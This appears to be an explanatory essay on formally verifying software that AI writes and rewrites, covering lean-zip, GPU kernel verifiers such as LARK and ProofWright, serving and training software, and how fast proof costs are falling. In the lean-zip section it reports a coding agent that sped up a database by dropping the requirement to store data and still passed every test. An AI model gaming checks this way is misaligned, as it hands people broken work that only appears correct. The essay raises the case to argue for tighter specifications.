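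### Fixing the specification while AI rewrites the code

With AI writing both code and proofs, a team can keep the specification fixed and let everything else change. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had Claude translate the compression library zlib from C into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed the library's existing tests. It then proved that for all data smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level,

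decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

De Moura told The Peterman Post that this took about a week. The next step was to write faster versions and prove them equivalent to the readable one.

AI agents have been optimizing the program, called lean-zip, ever since. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) explains that Lean checks the proof after each change, and the agents cannot keep a change until the proof works again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lean-zip is good evidence that a proof need not stop frequent optimization, at least for a program that runs one step at a time and has a clear public standard. None of these accounts gives the computing cost.

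Even this specification soon changed. Claude had chosen the 1 GiB limit only because it made the proof easier. By June 2026, it had been replaced by an output size limit that users can choose, according to Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean. The blog kirancodes also reports bugs that the proofs did not cover, in a part of lean-zip that reads archive files and in the software that runs Lean programs.

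The theorem leaves a loophole as well. It would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so only the tests and benchmarks ensure that lean-zip compresses anything. An agent told to make code faster might exploit such a loophole. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data, and still passed every test. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, so that a fast version must give the same results. LARK's PyTorch references serve the same purpose.

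### Changes that still require new work

| Design | Handles without new manual proof | New specification | New instruction | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified generator (Fiat Cryptography) | New primes and word sizes | A new algorithm needs its own proof | An unverified C compiler must use it correctly | Does not arise with integers |
| Translation validation (Alive2, seL4) | New optimizations, if the tool can follow them | The tool checks the new source code, but not whether it is what people want | Someone must define what it does | Alive2 checks exact floating-point results |
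| Proved rewrite rules (TensorRight) | New models and tensor sizes | New operations need definitions | No effect on the rules | The proofs ignore it |
| Re-proof at every change (s2n) | Most edits inside functions | People must update the specification and often the proof | The tool must support it | Does not arise with integers |
| Fixed specification (lean-zip) | Any rewrite that AI can prove correct | AI must prove a new theorem | An unverified compiler must use it correctly | Does not arise with integers and bytes |
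| Block-softmax lemma | Any block size or order | Irrelevant without softmax | No effect on the lemma | The lemma ignores it |

Fiat Cryptography, seL4, s2n and lean-zip all work with integers or bytes, where a result is either right or wrong, and they run on general-purpose processors. Their success is much weaker evidence that similar proofs would work for a GPU kernel that adds thousands of rounded numbers using an instruction introduced last year.

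## Can GPU kernels and serving software be verified as fast as they are rewritten?

Small GPU kernels can mostly be verified as fast as they are rewritten. In 2026, language models proved that GPU kernels for matrix multiplication and attention compute the right function. Each proof cost at most $200, and none of it was written by hand. A leading attention GPU kernel lasts a year or more, so there is plenty of time to prove its successor correct. But these proofs do not yet cover rounding, the newest matrix instructions or the number formats that large models mostly use, and no one has yet verified a complete serving system.

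### GPUVerify and the two-thread abstraction

Early work relied on automatic solvers. In 2011 Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research started GPUVerify, a tool that proves GPU kernels free of data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it.

Thousands of threads can run in too many orders for any tool to check them all. GPUVerify needs to check only one, because threads that synchronize only at barriers and never race give the same result in every order. It also needs to consider only two threads at a time, because every race is a conflict between two. It assumes only that the two threads are different, so the check covers every pair.

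Suppose each thread t writes to cell 2t and reads cell 2t + 1. No two threads write to the same cell, because different values of t give different values of 2t. No thread reads a cell that another writes, because all writes go to even-numbered cells and all reads come from odd-numbered ones. This argument holds for any number of threads. If each thread reads cell 2t + 2 instead, the solver finds a conflict between thread t's read and thread t + 1's write.

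GPUVerify assumes that other threads may have written anything to shared memory, rather than tracking what they do. This can cause false alarms when the memory cell a thread uses depends on a value another thread wrote, but few GPU kernels worked that way.

Loops were harder, because a verifier needs an invariant for each one. GPUVerify generated many candidate invariants from patterns in real code and discarded those it could not prove. If it missed the right one, it produced a race report that looked just like one for a real bug. Solver performance was also unpredictable. Switching to another solver could change the running time dramatically, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify. GPUVerify still handled most GPU kernels in the public benchmark suites and found several real races, but Donaldson concludes that the solvers' unpredictability limited it more than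 kernel size did. Such unpredictability is a serious weakness for code that changes often, as Amazon found when harmless edits broke the proofs of its authorization engine.

GPUVerify did not check results, either. A GPU kernel that filled its output with zeros would have passed.

### ProofWright: a language model guides the solver

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the solver but has a language model write the hints it needs. It uses VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs in which threads share a total permission of 1 for each memory cell. A thread needs the whole permission to write to a cell and any fraction of it to read, so no thread can write to a cell while another has access to it. The language model annotates the code with the permissions each thread holds, and VerCors checks them.

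Researchers tested ProofWright on 100 GPU kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for KernelBench, a benchmark in which models turn PyTorch programs into fast GPU kernels. ProofWright proved 74 of them free of data races and illegal memory accesses, in about three minutes each on average. Verification failed on 17 because the solver was unstable. One of these proofs failed on a correct program but succeeded when the researchers deleted the last two terms of a sum. Verification failed on the other 9 because the model could not work out the permissions. Without a guide that it had compiled from its own earlier successes, ProofWright verified at most 13 of the 100.

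Proving that the results were correct was much harder. ProofWright did so for 14 GPU kernels, all of them simple ones in which each thread computes one output. Even these proofs depended on manual checking, because the model proved in Rocq that two formulas agree and then translated the formula into a VerCors annotation that people had to check by hand.

The paper's own example shows how an error can pass verification. The Rocq proof establishes that ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, but the printed GPU kernel and its annotation both omit the brackets, giving x + |x|/2. For x = 2, this equals 3 instead of 2. The omission may be only a misprint, but VerCors would not reject the kernel because of it, since the code matches the annotation.

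### How LARK verifies a GPU kernel

LARK closes this gap by fixing the theorem before any language model sees the GPU kernel. For every input x, and every starting state of the GPU that holds x in the agreed place, the GPU kernel must finish without a fault and leave S(x) in the output, where S is the PyTorch reference. Zhang and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. Once per language, people write the machine model and compare it with a real GPU. This comparison exposed a definition that used eˣ for an instruction that computes 2ˣ.
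2. A fixed program translates the GPU kernel into Lean. It then turns the translation back into text, which must match the original byte for byte.
3. LARK proves that no two threads conflict between barriers. If W(t) is the set of cells that thread t writes and R(t) the set it reads, then W(s) must not overlap with W(t) or R(t) for any s ≠ t. The translator writes most of these proofs itself, and an agent attempts the rest.
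4. An agent rearranges the long list of instructions into loops and proves that the rearranged version does the same thing.
5. An agent proves that the rearranged version computes S.

Lean checks every proof, and its error messages go back to the agent for another attempt.

Like GPUVerify, LARK can treat threads as if they ran one after another once it has ruled out races. A theorem from a 1975 paper by Richard Lipton justifies this. LARK relies on the published theorem and does not prove it in Lean.

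### What LARK proved, and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 tasks with a single operation, such as softmax, and 5 that combine several, such as attention. They used the languages PTX and CUDA for Nvidia chips and HIP for AMD chips.

| Tasks | Language model | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations | GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| | GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 |
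| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 combined operations | Opus 5.5 | 5 | Not tried | Not tried |
| | GLM 5.3 | 1 | Not tried | Not tried |

The GPU kernels in the failed runs were correct, but the models ran out of attempts or money. None of the four models verified depthwise convolution in any language. None verified batched matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips either, but GLM 5.3 verified the AMD version, which ran one group of threads per block instead of four. The team did not try Opus 5.5 on these two tasks. LARK rejected all 42 GPU kernels that the team had deliberately broken, for example by removing a barrier or changing a plus to a minus.

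The most practical test used ten GPU kernels from public projects, including the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. LARK verified nine. The tenth, a softmax from the training program llm.c, had a data race in which one thread read a cell that another might be writing. The program discards the value, so the results are still correct and testing them would not reveal the race. After a one-line fix, LARK verified it too.

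The team had to adapt all ten first, though, and for eight of the nine that passed, the adaptation changed what the code does. Most of these changes were small, such as reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The largest was to a matrix multiplication for 4-bit weights. The team removed the step that unpacks the weights, and that step is arguably the main reason for having a special GPU kernel. A company that rewrites its code every month would have to repeat such adaptations or extend LARK to make them unnecessary.

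GLM 5.3's successful PTX proofs of single operations used an average of 315 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. Opus 5.5 used 107 million and 1.7 million for the harder combined tasks. Most of the input is the earlier conversation, which the agent rereads at every turn. Including failed attempts, GLM 5.3's proofs on Nvidia chips cost about $73 each. Opus 5.5 had a spending limit of $100 for one combined task and $200 for the other four, and finished all five within these limits.

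Lean spent 6 to 8 minutes checking proofs in each Opus 5.5 run, and 18 to 60 minutes in runs with the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues don't report total times, but at 100 tokens a second a model would need about five hours to write 1.7 million tokens, and almost a day to write 8 million.

At these prices, frequent rewrites hardly matter. If a proof costs $200 and the company has to replace it every week, verification breaks even at a benefit of about $10,400 a year, or roughly the cost of a week of an engineer's time. But $200 per proof would be expensive for an AI agent that tries a thousand versions of a GPU kernel in search of a faster one. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend running cheap tests first and trying to verify only the most promising candidates.

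Longer GPU kernels may also be feasible to verify. For each of the three models with enough successful proofs to measure, the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the length of the compiled program. In seL4, proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved, but the statement about a GPU kernel can stay short however long the code becomes.

### New languages and new instructions

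Zhang and colleagues built LARK for PTX first. Adding CUDA took at most 39 person-days. Adding HIP took less than half as much code as adding CUDA, and 91% of its translator was identical to CUDA's. The main change to the shared machine model was to let the size of thread groups vary, because AMD's chip uses groups of 64 and Nvidia's uses groups of 32. Nvidia replaces its fastest matrix instructions after about two years, so a few weeks of work per language or chip would be acceptable.

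So far, however, LARK supports only older instructions. It rejects asynchronous instructions, which copy data or multiply matrices in the background while a thread does other work. FlashAttention-3 depends on the H100's version of these instructions and FlashAttention-4 on the B200's, so LARK could not verify either. It also rejects BF16 and 8-bit numbers, both of which DeepSeek-V4 uses.

On the 14 PTX tasks with an available vendor library, LARK's verified GPU kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the best library. But the tasks were tiny, and most took only 2 to 7 microseconds. On batched matrix multiplication, Nvidia's library, which uses the instructions that LARK rejects, was 1.3 times as fast as the verified version.

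Zhang and colleagues say that each missing feature needs only a new definition or lemma generator. That seems plausible for number formats, since LARK treats all numbers as exact, but optimistic for asynchronous instructions. LARK assumes that all work between two barriers is finished by the second one, but a background copy can start before a barrier and finish after it. The machine model would need to represent unfinished work, and the proofs about races would have to account for it.

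### Why exact numbers hide rounding errors

A GPU kernel can implement the right formula and still give a badly wrong answer. Suppose it adds 4,096 ones and stores the running total as a 16-bit floating-point number. Just above 2,048, this format can represent only even integers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 and the total stays there, at half the correct answer. LARK, which leaves rounding to tests, could certify this program because it is correct in exact arithmetic.

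Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the 32-bit result to match the reference bit for bit. They use TorchLean, a Lean library that defines PyTorch's operations for any type of number, so the same definition of softmax works for both real and 32-bit numbers. They translated 30 KernelBench programs into TorchLean and proved that each translation matched its specification. The translations and proofs don't depend on the GPU kernel, so they would remain valid however often it is rewritten.

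The floating-point standard recommends but does not require correct rounding for the exponential function, so the function has no standard 32-bit result. Browne and colleagues therefore treat it as an unknown function e. Their proof for the sigmoid works because the GPU kernel and the reference both compute 1/(1 + e(−x)) with the same e, so their results are equal whatever e is. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster approximate exponential for another function, the system treated the approximation as a different unknown function and the proof failed.

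Each language model had up to five attempts at each problem. One part of the system checked the result in Lean, and another used VerCors to check for races and illegal memory accesses.

| Type of GPU kernel | Problems | Opus 5: result / safety / both | GPT-5.6 Terra: result / safety / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input per output | 11 | 11 / 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 4 |
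| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 / 23 / 22 | 18 / 23 / 11 |

The Opus 5 runs took about 9 hours in total on one workstation, or 18 minutes per problem, and the GPT-5.6 Terra runs took about 14 hours. Browne and colleagues chose problems that their translator could handle, so these results do not show that the system is better than LARK.

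Some failures revealed real differences from the reference. All five of GPT-5.6 Terra's attempts at softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. Other rejected GPU kernels were fine. For example, VerCors at first rejected a safe matrix multiplication from Opus 5 because the annotations did not state the array sizes. The models also repeated a lot of work because the system cleared its library of lemmas after each problem. They proved one fact about output arrays again in more than fifty runs. A permanent library would be an easy way to avoid this repetition.

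However, requiring identical bits rules out most reordering of additions. Most fast GPU kernels, including every version of FlashAttention, split long sums among threads, so they would usually fail that test.

A better specification for them would limit the error. When a program adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ in any order,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 16-bit numbers u is 1/2,048, so with 4,096 terms the error could be about twice the sum of the absolute values, and the bound guarantees nothing useful. With a 32-bit running total u is about 1/17,000,000, and the bound is about 0.02%. A specification based on this bound would reject the faulty program above but allow programmers to reorder the additions. None of these three systems proves such bounds.

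### Serving software and the Keystone project

Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, recently started Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves language models. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding it. The specification they will verify it against is the model's next-token function. Donaldson describes plans but no results, though three of the server optimizations he names show what a proof would involve.

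When two requests start with the same text, prefix caching computes the keys and values for that text only once. This is correct because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the first layer, the key and value for token i depend only on that token. If the inputs to a layer at positions 1 to i depend only on the first i tokens, then so does its output at position i. By induction this holds for every layer, so two requests with the same first n tokens have the same first n keys and values.

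Paged attention stores keys and values in blocks of B tokens scattered across memory, and each request r has a table Tᵣ that lists its blocks. A proof would need the invariant that, for every stored token i of request r, counting from zero, block Tᵣ(⌊i/B⌋) holds that token's key and value at position i mod B. Every operation that assigns, shares or frees a block must preserve this invariant. If the server freed a block that a request was still using and reassigned it to another user's request, the first user's answer could be wrong and could depend on the other user's text.

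Continuous batching lets new requests join a batch while others are still running. In exact arithmetic, each request's result would depend only on its own data. Because GPUs round, however, a different batch size can change the order of additions and therefore the result, unless the developer prevents this, as DeepSeek does.

These arguments depend on the attention design but not on the chip, so they could remain valid after many GPU kernels have been replaced. DeepSeek-V4, for example, stores different kinds of entries in different layers, so a team would have to restate the invariant for paged attention.

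The next-token function also leaves out some of the failures that worry Donaldson. A server overloaded by an attacker returns no answers rather than wrong ones, so protection against such attacks needs its own specification. Proofs about GPU kernels also may not provide everything the server needs. LARK's theorem does not rule out writes outside the agreed buffers, so a kernel verified with LARK could still overwrite another user's block. VerCors does rule out such writes, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches.

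### Distributed training

Distributed training already has working verifiers, and they cope well with change because they check each new plan automatically. A simple plan splits a matrix product between two chips. If A₁ and A₂ are the left and right halves of A, and B₁ and B₂ the top and bottom halves of B, then

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Each chip computes one product, and an all-reduce adds the products. Lu and colleagues built TrainVerify to prove that a whole training step split across chips is equivalent to the original model's, using symbols in place of numbers. To make this feasible, TrainVerify shrinks the tensors and divides the computation into stages that it checks in parallel. If both versions of every stage give equal outputs for equal inputs, the complete split computation must match the original model.

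The largest plan took 47 hours to check, which is acceptable before a training run lasting weeks but too slow for engineers who try several plans a day. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* instead applies known rewriting rules until the two computations match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* points out that developers' changes are often specific to one framework and hard to list in advance. Each new optimization may therefore need a new rule before the verifier can accept it.

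Some developers of training software still rely on comparing losses. *AutoParallel* (2026) presents a system that automatically chooses how to spread PyTorch training across chips. To test it, the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 1,000 steps, once with their system and once with an existing trainer. Over the last 100 steps, the losses differed by an average of 0.80%. Changing only the layout of the existing trainer produced a difference of 0.82%, so the difference between the two systems was within normal variation.

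This is good evidence against a serious fault, but a smaller one could go unnoticed within that variation. Lu and colleagues cite numerical noise as one reason testing is not enough, and Amazon's engineers found 32 silent errors in training runs whose loss kept falling. AutoParallel considers only plans that are equivalent, under its rules, to running the model on one chip. Proving each rule once, as TensorRight did for many of XLA's rules, would cover every plan AutoParallel could choose, but not the code that carries out the plan.

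### The missing links between proofs

Nobody has yet connected these proofs into one that runs from a model's definition to the machine code. TrainVerify assumes the GPU kernels are correct. LARK proves results about kernels for fixed tensor sizes and assumes the compiler translates them correctly. Training also needs kernels that compute gradients, but LARK and Browne et al. tested only kernels for the forward pass.

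The projects use different definitions of PyTorch's operations. ProofWright has its own Rocq library of 99 operations, LARK uses Lean definitions that agents helped to write, Browne and colleagues use TorchLean, and TrainVerify has its own symbolic versions. A proof about softmax in one system therefore can't be used directly in another until someone proves that the two definitions agree. These operations change far more slowly than the code that implements them, so a shared library of definitions would stay useful much longer than any proof about a particular GPU kernel.

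## How fast is AI lowering the cost of proof?

Proofs of GPU kernels for $200 or less are part of a wider fall in cost. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found the then-new Claude Code surprisingly good at working in proof assistants. It completed many complex steps alone but still needed a human to manage the project. By late 2026, AI agents had proved properties of 123 existing software libraries and of the code that protects Signal messages. New proofs now take far less human labour than before. We are much less certain how far the cost of repairing proofs has fallen, and repair matters more for software that keeps changing.

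### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random or odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, turned such tests into theorems, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A fuzz test shows only that the program survived the inputs tried so far. The theorem covers all of them up to a size limit:

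For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that stops the program if something happens that the programmer thought impossible. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all.

Claude proved the theorem for 239 fuzz tests across the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so they do not assume that the compiler is correct. OpenNET's Russian account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that they total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude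 also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The bugs that caused crashes had to be fixed before the theorem could be proved.

Using existing tests avoided the need to write 239 specifications by hand, but a theorem does not apply to any function that its test never calls. OpenNET also states that the proofs leave out problems caused by multiple threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware. Software that serves AI models uses many threads, so the method would need a substantial extension to cover a whole server. OpenNET does not report the hours people worked or the computing cost.

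Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the public standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

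### Why seL4 is the wrong yardstick

The first seL4 proof and the 180-million-line project proved different kinds of statement, so comparing their line counts is of very little use. At the seL4 proof's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years.

A program that never crashes can still be wrong, like a sorting function that returns its input unchanged. seL4's specification defines what every system call must do, and proving that the kernel meets it took more than 150 invariants. A no-crash proof needs only the invariants that keep the program from failing, for example that an index never runs past the end of an array. The no-crash statement is also short and hardly changes from one library to the next. Since proofs tend to grow much faster than the statements they prove, a short, fixed statement saves a great deal of work.

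The new proofs are stronger in other ways. They cover machine code, whereas the 2009 seL4 proof stopped at C, and they cover libraries that were not designed to be verified.

Lines of proof are also a poor measure of work when an AI writes them, because there is little pressure to keep a proof short if the checker accepts a long one. The totals are also uncertain. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits the same project with a billion lines, more than five times OpenNET's figure. A fair comparison would require proving seL4's own specification again with current AI and recording the cost.

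### Signal's code, a complete x86 program and six instruction sets

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind showed that AI could also prove much richer statements about existing code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes agents that verified the 64-bit Arm machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. The verified properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read older messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access.

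An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs on their own. Lean checked the proofs against the approved specifications. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's original C code. The description of Arm instructions within it should last, since it does not depend on Signal.

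Anthropic acknowledges that most people run its 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with a different standard C library from the one in its proofs. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to cover x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a Linux program's run from launch to exit. The project began in mid-September 2026, and the proof came out on October 30. The proof shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the proof limits what the program can do before it crashes.

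Start-up is a large part of the difficulty. glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use, chooses versions of some functions at start-up to suit the processor. In the verified program, its function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic's proofs cover, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. The x86 proof assumes the exact processor model the team used. glibc might choose different code on another processor, so a hardware upgrade could invalidate the proof even if the program hadn't changed.

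The proofs by Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic verify machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base but ties each proof to one build of the program. A new compiler version or optimization setting produces different machine code from the same source, and the proof then has to be revised. For software that changes every week, this approach makes sense only if AI does nearly all of the revision.

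Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. For each algorithm, the models write separate assembly code for six instruction sets. They then prove in Lean that each version computes what the specification requires and that its running time reveals nothing about secret data. The library includes every algorithm that the Python package pyca/cryptography uses.

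Cryptographic functions are much easier to move to a new processor than seL4 was, because they are short and mostly independent of each other. The same is true of many GPU kernels, although those also run thousands of threads. The library's developers say they can make the assembly as intricate as they like for speed, because the proof ensures it is still safe. Fiat Cryptography's developers, by contrast, had to accept slower code on one common curve.

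### What five weeks of one specialist's time produced

Most of these projects came from companies with large computing budgets. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes in detail what one person can do with consumer subscriptions. Between July 6 and August 11, 2026, Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents. They spent most of that time on mathematics and produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean. In the last seven days they built a verified compiler for a small language, a program that switches a processor between tasks, and the design of a RISC-V processor. The compiler has 5,067 lines of Lean, about an eighth of CompCert's total, but it translates a much simpler language.

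The guarantees get weaker closer to the physical chip. Lean checks the proofs about the software and about some circuits that a verified program generated. Automatic solvers then check that the later design files match the earlier ones. Agents wrote most of the rest of the circuit description directly. In the first version of the design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells), or 32%, came from the Lean-checked part. Hickey does not give the share for the final version, which has 1,468 flip-flops. Nobody has tested the chip, which the manufacturer expects to deliver in May 2027.

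Hickey measured the work done in the last 4.9 days of the project. The agents wrote 28 million output tokens and inserted 56,951 lines of Lean, or about 490 tokens per line (the paper gives 376). Hickey was engaged for 37 hours, or almost eight hours a day. The first count, 44 hours, was too high because the logs had recorded some of an agent's typing as Hickey's.

A subscription does not show what each proof cost, but list prices give a rough idea. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports prices that imply $25 per million output tokens for the previous model, Opus 5. At that price, the measured output would cost about $700. If Hickey's agents reread as much earlier text as Opus 5.5 did in the LARK tests, the input would add about $900 at Opus 5's reduced price for repeated text. At $500,000 per person-year, the 37 hours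 would be worth about $9,300, several times the computing cost. Cheaper tokens alone would therefore save little on a project like this one, and the larger saving would come from agents that need less supervision.

How much supervision they need depends on the task. In the mathematics part of the project, 43% of the saved changes arrived during periods of at least an hour in which Hickey gave no instructions. In the part with the compiler and chip, the share was 24%, and only one change arrived during a period of eight hours or more without instructions.

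*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes a purely mathematical task that needed even less supervision. Traytel, who works on tools that connect AI agents to Isabelle, asked Claude to translate the main result of a financial mathematics paper into Isabelle. After three weeks, Claude had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines, about half the length of the first seL4 proof. Traytel describes himself as "quite clueless" about the subject and mostly encouraged Claude to keep going. But the financial mathematics paper already contained the statement and a proof that people could follow, and software rarely comes with either.

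Hickey is a former Caltech professor who had helped build a proof system, so other people might need far more time. The paper also reports that Hickey measured how much verification added to the cost of the work and shared the ratio internally. A second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52, and Hickey withdrew it the same day. Most of the cost figures here also come from a single run, so they could be wrong by a similar factor.

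### Repairing a proof or writing a new one

All of these results are first proofs. After the code changes, a team can repair the old proof or have AI write a new one, and evidence on both is limited.

Lean FRO describes one large repair in which Claude adapted the proofs for the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker makes sure that a program never uses a reference to data that is no longer valid. The repair took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, so it was four to five times as fast. This is a single case, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison.

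Other evidence is less direct. The agents that optimize lean-zip routinely repair its proofs, but the published accounts give no success rate. Benchmarks tend not to measure proof repair. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a collection of problems in which an AI writes programs and proves them correct in Lean. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but it started each one from scratch, so it never had to work out which parts of an old proof a change had broken.

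Theorem's work on translation is closer to rewriting a component. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that uses the original code as the specification for its replacement, so nobody has to write a new specification. AI models used it to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and to prove the translations correct. The models handled 97% on their own. People then solved six very hard statements in about two working days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. The approach suits rewrites meant to change only speed, the usual reason to replace a GPU kernel, but it does not help when the new version is supposed to behave differently.

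A little algebra shows when it is cheaper to start again. As before, let C be the cost of the first proof by hand, and r the cost of a repair as a share of C. Suppose AI has made new proofs F times cheaper and repairs f times cheaper. A new proof then costs C/F and a repair costs rC/f, so a new proof is cheaper if

F/f > 1/r

When seL4's developers added reply capabilities, repairing the proof took about 9% of the work of the first proof. For a change like that, a new proof would take less work than a repair only if AI had reduced the work of new proofs by a factor 11 times larger than for repairs. If repairs now take 4.5 times less work, as in the Move project, new proofs would have to take about 50 times less. For a local optimization, where the repair took about 0.1% of the original work, they would have to take 4,500 times less.

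Teams will therefore probably keep repairing the proofs of large systems after small changes, and may start again after a redesign. For a small GPU kernel, both options take so little work that the choice hardly matters. The options also overlap, because an agent writing a new proof can consult the old one, which contains invariants that were hard to find and many of which will still hold.

### Forecasts

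The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted this development in *Prediction* (December 2025). He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs, and imagined that AI could write them without these experts "in the next few years". He expected formal verification to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future", but gave no date or probability. Like Donaldson, he argued that a language model's false proofs do no harm, because the checker rejects them. He also thought that programmers' habits would soon hold verification back more than the technology would.

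Keles had made a similar prediction in the same month and declared in November 2026 that it had come true, citing a surge of verification startups, the Anthropic project and interest from people who lead development of AI programming tools. These are good signs of attention and capability, but they do not show how much of the software companies run has a proof. Keles remains wary of the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean many different things and verified systems can still have bugs.

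In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave each of three large verifications an over 80% chance of succeeding by the end of 2027. These odds imply at least a 40% chance that all three will succeed, and about 51% if the outcomes are independent. The later results with Signal and the 123 libraries make large verifications look more likely, although success on one kind of code does not guarantee success on another.

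### Can we calculate a rate of decline?

The calculation of when to start a project used g, the rate at which the cost of proof falls each year. To measure g, we would need the cost of proving the same statement about the same code at two dates, but the available comparisons are much rougher.

| Comparison | Before | After | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the Move borrow checker's proofs | 5–6 months (estimate) | 27 working days | 4–5 |
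| Verified translation of a textbook | 2¾ person-years (estimate) | 2 person-days, plus computing | About 300 |
| A typical task with Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 5 | $1.00 | $0.60 | 1.7 |

The first two rows compare AI with people, so they show a single drop of uncertain size, not a yearly rate. The textbook figure excludes the work of building the tool, and the company that built the tool supplied the estimate of human effort.

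The third row compares two AI models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less for typical work, because its tokens are cheaper and it needs fewer of them. The price of rereading earlier text fell by 60%, which matters a great deal for agents that write proofs. One such upgrade a year would reduce computing costs by 40% and two by 64%, so the yearly halving in the earlier example is a reasonable guess for computing costs. The comparison doesn't cover human supervision, which was probably the larger part of the cost in Hickey's project.

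A past drop in the work needed for a proof also affects the decision differently from an expected one. In the earlier example, the first proof took 20 person-years and the work required halved each year, so the benefit had to exceed 18 person-years a year. If AI has already cut the first proof to 2 person-years, the threshold is 1.8, even if the work required keeps halving. A further drop could still make waiting worthwhile, but the company would be putting off much less work.

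## What does waiting not make cheaper?

A falling cost of proof is a reason to wait only for the part of a project that actually gets cheaper. A project also needs a specification, a model of the hardware, a checker that people can trust, and engineers who are willing to use the result. If P is the cost of the part that gets cheaper, the rule for starting now becomes

b > C(d + kr) + gP

In the earlier example, C was 20 person-years, the effort required halved every year and the threshold was 18 person-years a year. If half of the 20 goes into work that would take just as much effort later, P is 10 and the threshold falls to about 11. Half is a plausible guess, since the code, specification and proofs together took only a third of the effort on Amazon's authorization engine.

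### Software that nobody can specify

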